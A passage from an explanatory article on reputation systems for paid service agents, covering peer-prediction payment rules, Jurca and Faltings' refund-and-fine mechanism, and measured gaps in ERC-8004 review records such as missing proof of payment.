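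$$\text{payment}=\begin{cases}1-(1-x)^2 & \text{if the other client reports a good outcome}\\ 1-x^2 & \text{if the other client reports a bad outcome}\end{cases}$$

Under this rule, a client earns the most on average when its forecast matches the true probability. If others are honest, a client that had a bad outcome can expect 0.75 units of money for reporting it and 0.68 for falsely reporting a good one. Because the difference is small, the payments may need to be large. If the client would lose $1 by complaining, for example through retaliation, each unit has to be worth more than about $13.

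Clients earn more by being honest only if other clients are honest too. If everyone else always reports a good outcome, praise earns 0.94 units and a truthful complaint earns 0.72. Universal praise is then stable, and it pays each client more than universal honesty does. A payment scheme meant to produce a two-sided record could therefore pay people to keep a positive-only one. Comparing some reports with the results of independent inspections would make universal praise harder to sustain, because an inspector wouldn't always report a good outcome.

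#### When the provider chooses whom to cheat

The comparison also requires that clients of the same provider have related experiences. Jurca and Faltings give the example of a web service that handles every request with the same program, so if it works badly for one client, it will probably work badly for others. But a barber decides how much care to take with each customer, so one customer's bad shave may be of little use in predicting how the next customer will be treated.

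If a client expects the same reports from others whether its own outcome was good or bad, honest reports earn no more than false ones. These payments are therefore not guaranteed to work against an agent that chooses which clients to cheat, the kind of cheat buyers most need to hear about.

Jurca and Faltings propose another mechanism for such providers, which relies on repeat clients. After each job, the provider can admit that it failed and refund the client. If it claims success instead, the client reports on the job. If the client disagrees with the provider, one of them must be lying, so the system penalises both by lowering the provider's reputation and charging the client a small fine.

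A provider has reason to be honest because a client it cheats will leave. If future business is valuable enough, the provider does its best every time and admits its accidental failures, so the record is accurate.

But there are other stable outcomes, because an honest complaint costs the client a fine and the client may have no better provider to switch to. Suppose a service costs $10 and is worth $20 to the client, while a completely reliable competitor charges $11. Switching would cost the client an extra $1 per job, and it loses $20 worth of service each time it is cheated, so it is better off staying as long as the provider cheats on fewer than one job in 20. If the client also avoids the fine by reporting those jobs as successes, the record will contain no bad outcomes.

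Jurca and Faltings show that this hidden cheating has limits. Clients tolerate less of it when they have cheaper alternatives. A client can also refuse to lie and pay the fine each time, until the provider realises that cheating this client always leads to a bad report. Such a reputation for honesty costs less to build when the fine is smaller, and a program with a fixed, visible rule to report every failure might build one quickly. The mechanism offers little help to one-off clients, though, because they can't threaten to leave.

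### Tying reports to real transactions

Accepting reports only from real clients would block many false ones. When eBay introduced feedback in 1996, any member could rate any other, but by 2000 it had restricted ratings to people who had traded with each other.

Few ERC-8004 reviewers attach the optional proof of payment. On each chain, between 98.7% and 100% of the records had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had paid anyone during the study period using the type of payment that agents normally use.

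Optional proof also has little value because nobody checks it. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the records that claimed to include proof of payment, the same share as for records without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues recommend that each report refer to a settled payment or a confirmed task, and that the registry verify it.

A record can be hard to verify even when the payment it cites is real. Of 669 records on Base that cited a payment by its unique number, 668 led to the same escrow account, which holds clients' money until the work is done. The deposits don't identify the job, and the escrow later pays the agent at a different address from the one in the ERC-8004 registry. So the marketplace that runs the escrow would have to show which job and agent each deposit was for.

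Even with verification, an agent could pay an accomplice for praise and get the money back later, minus a small fee. Xiong and colleagues suggest giving more weight to reviewers who have paid more, or requiring a deposit that a reviewer loses if a dispute shows the report to be false. Both would make manipulating scores more expensive. But a deposit could also discourage honest complaints, because a cheated client would have to risk more money to make one.

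Proof of payment also doesn't make anyone write a report. Clients who don't write one are missing from the registry unless it records every paid job. With that record, buyers could apply Nosko and Tadelis's measure to agents.
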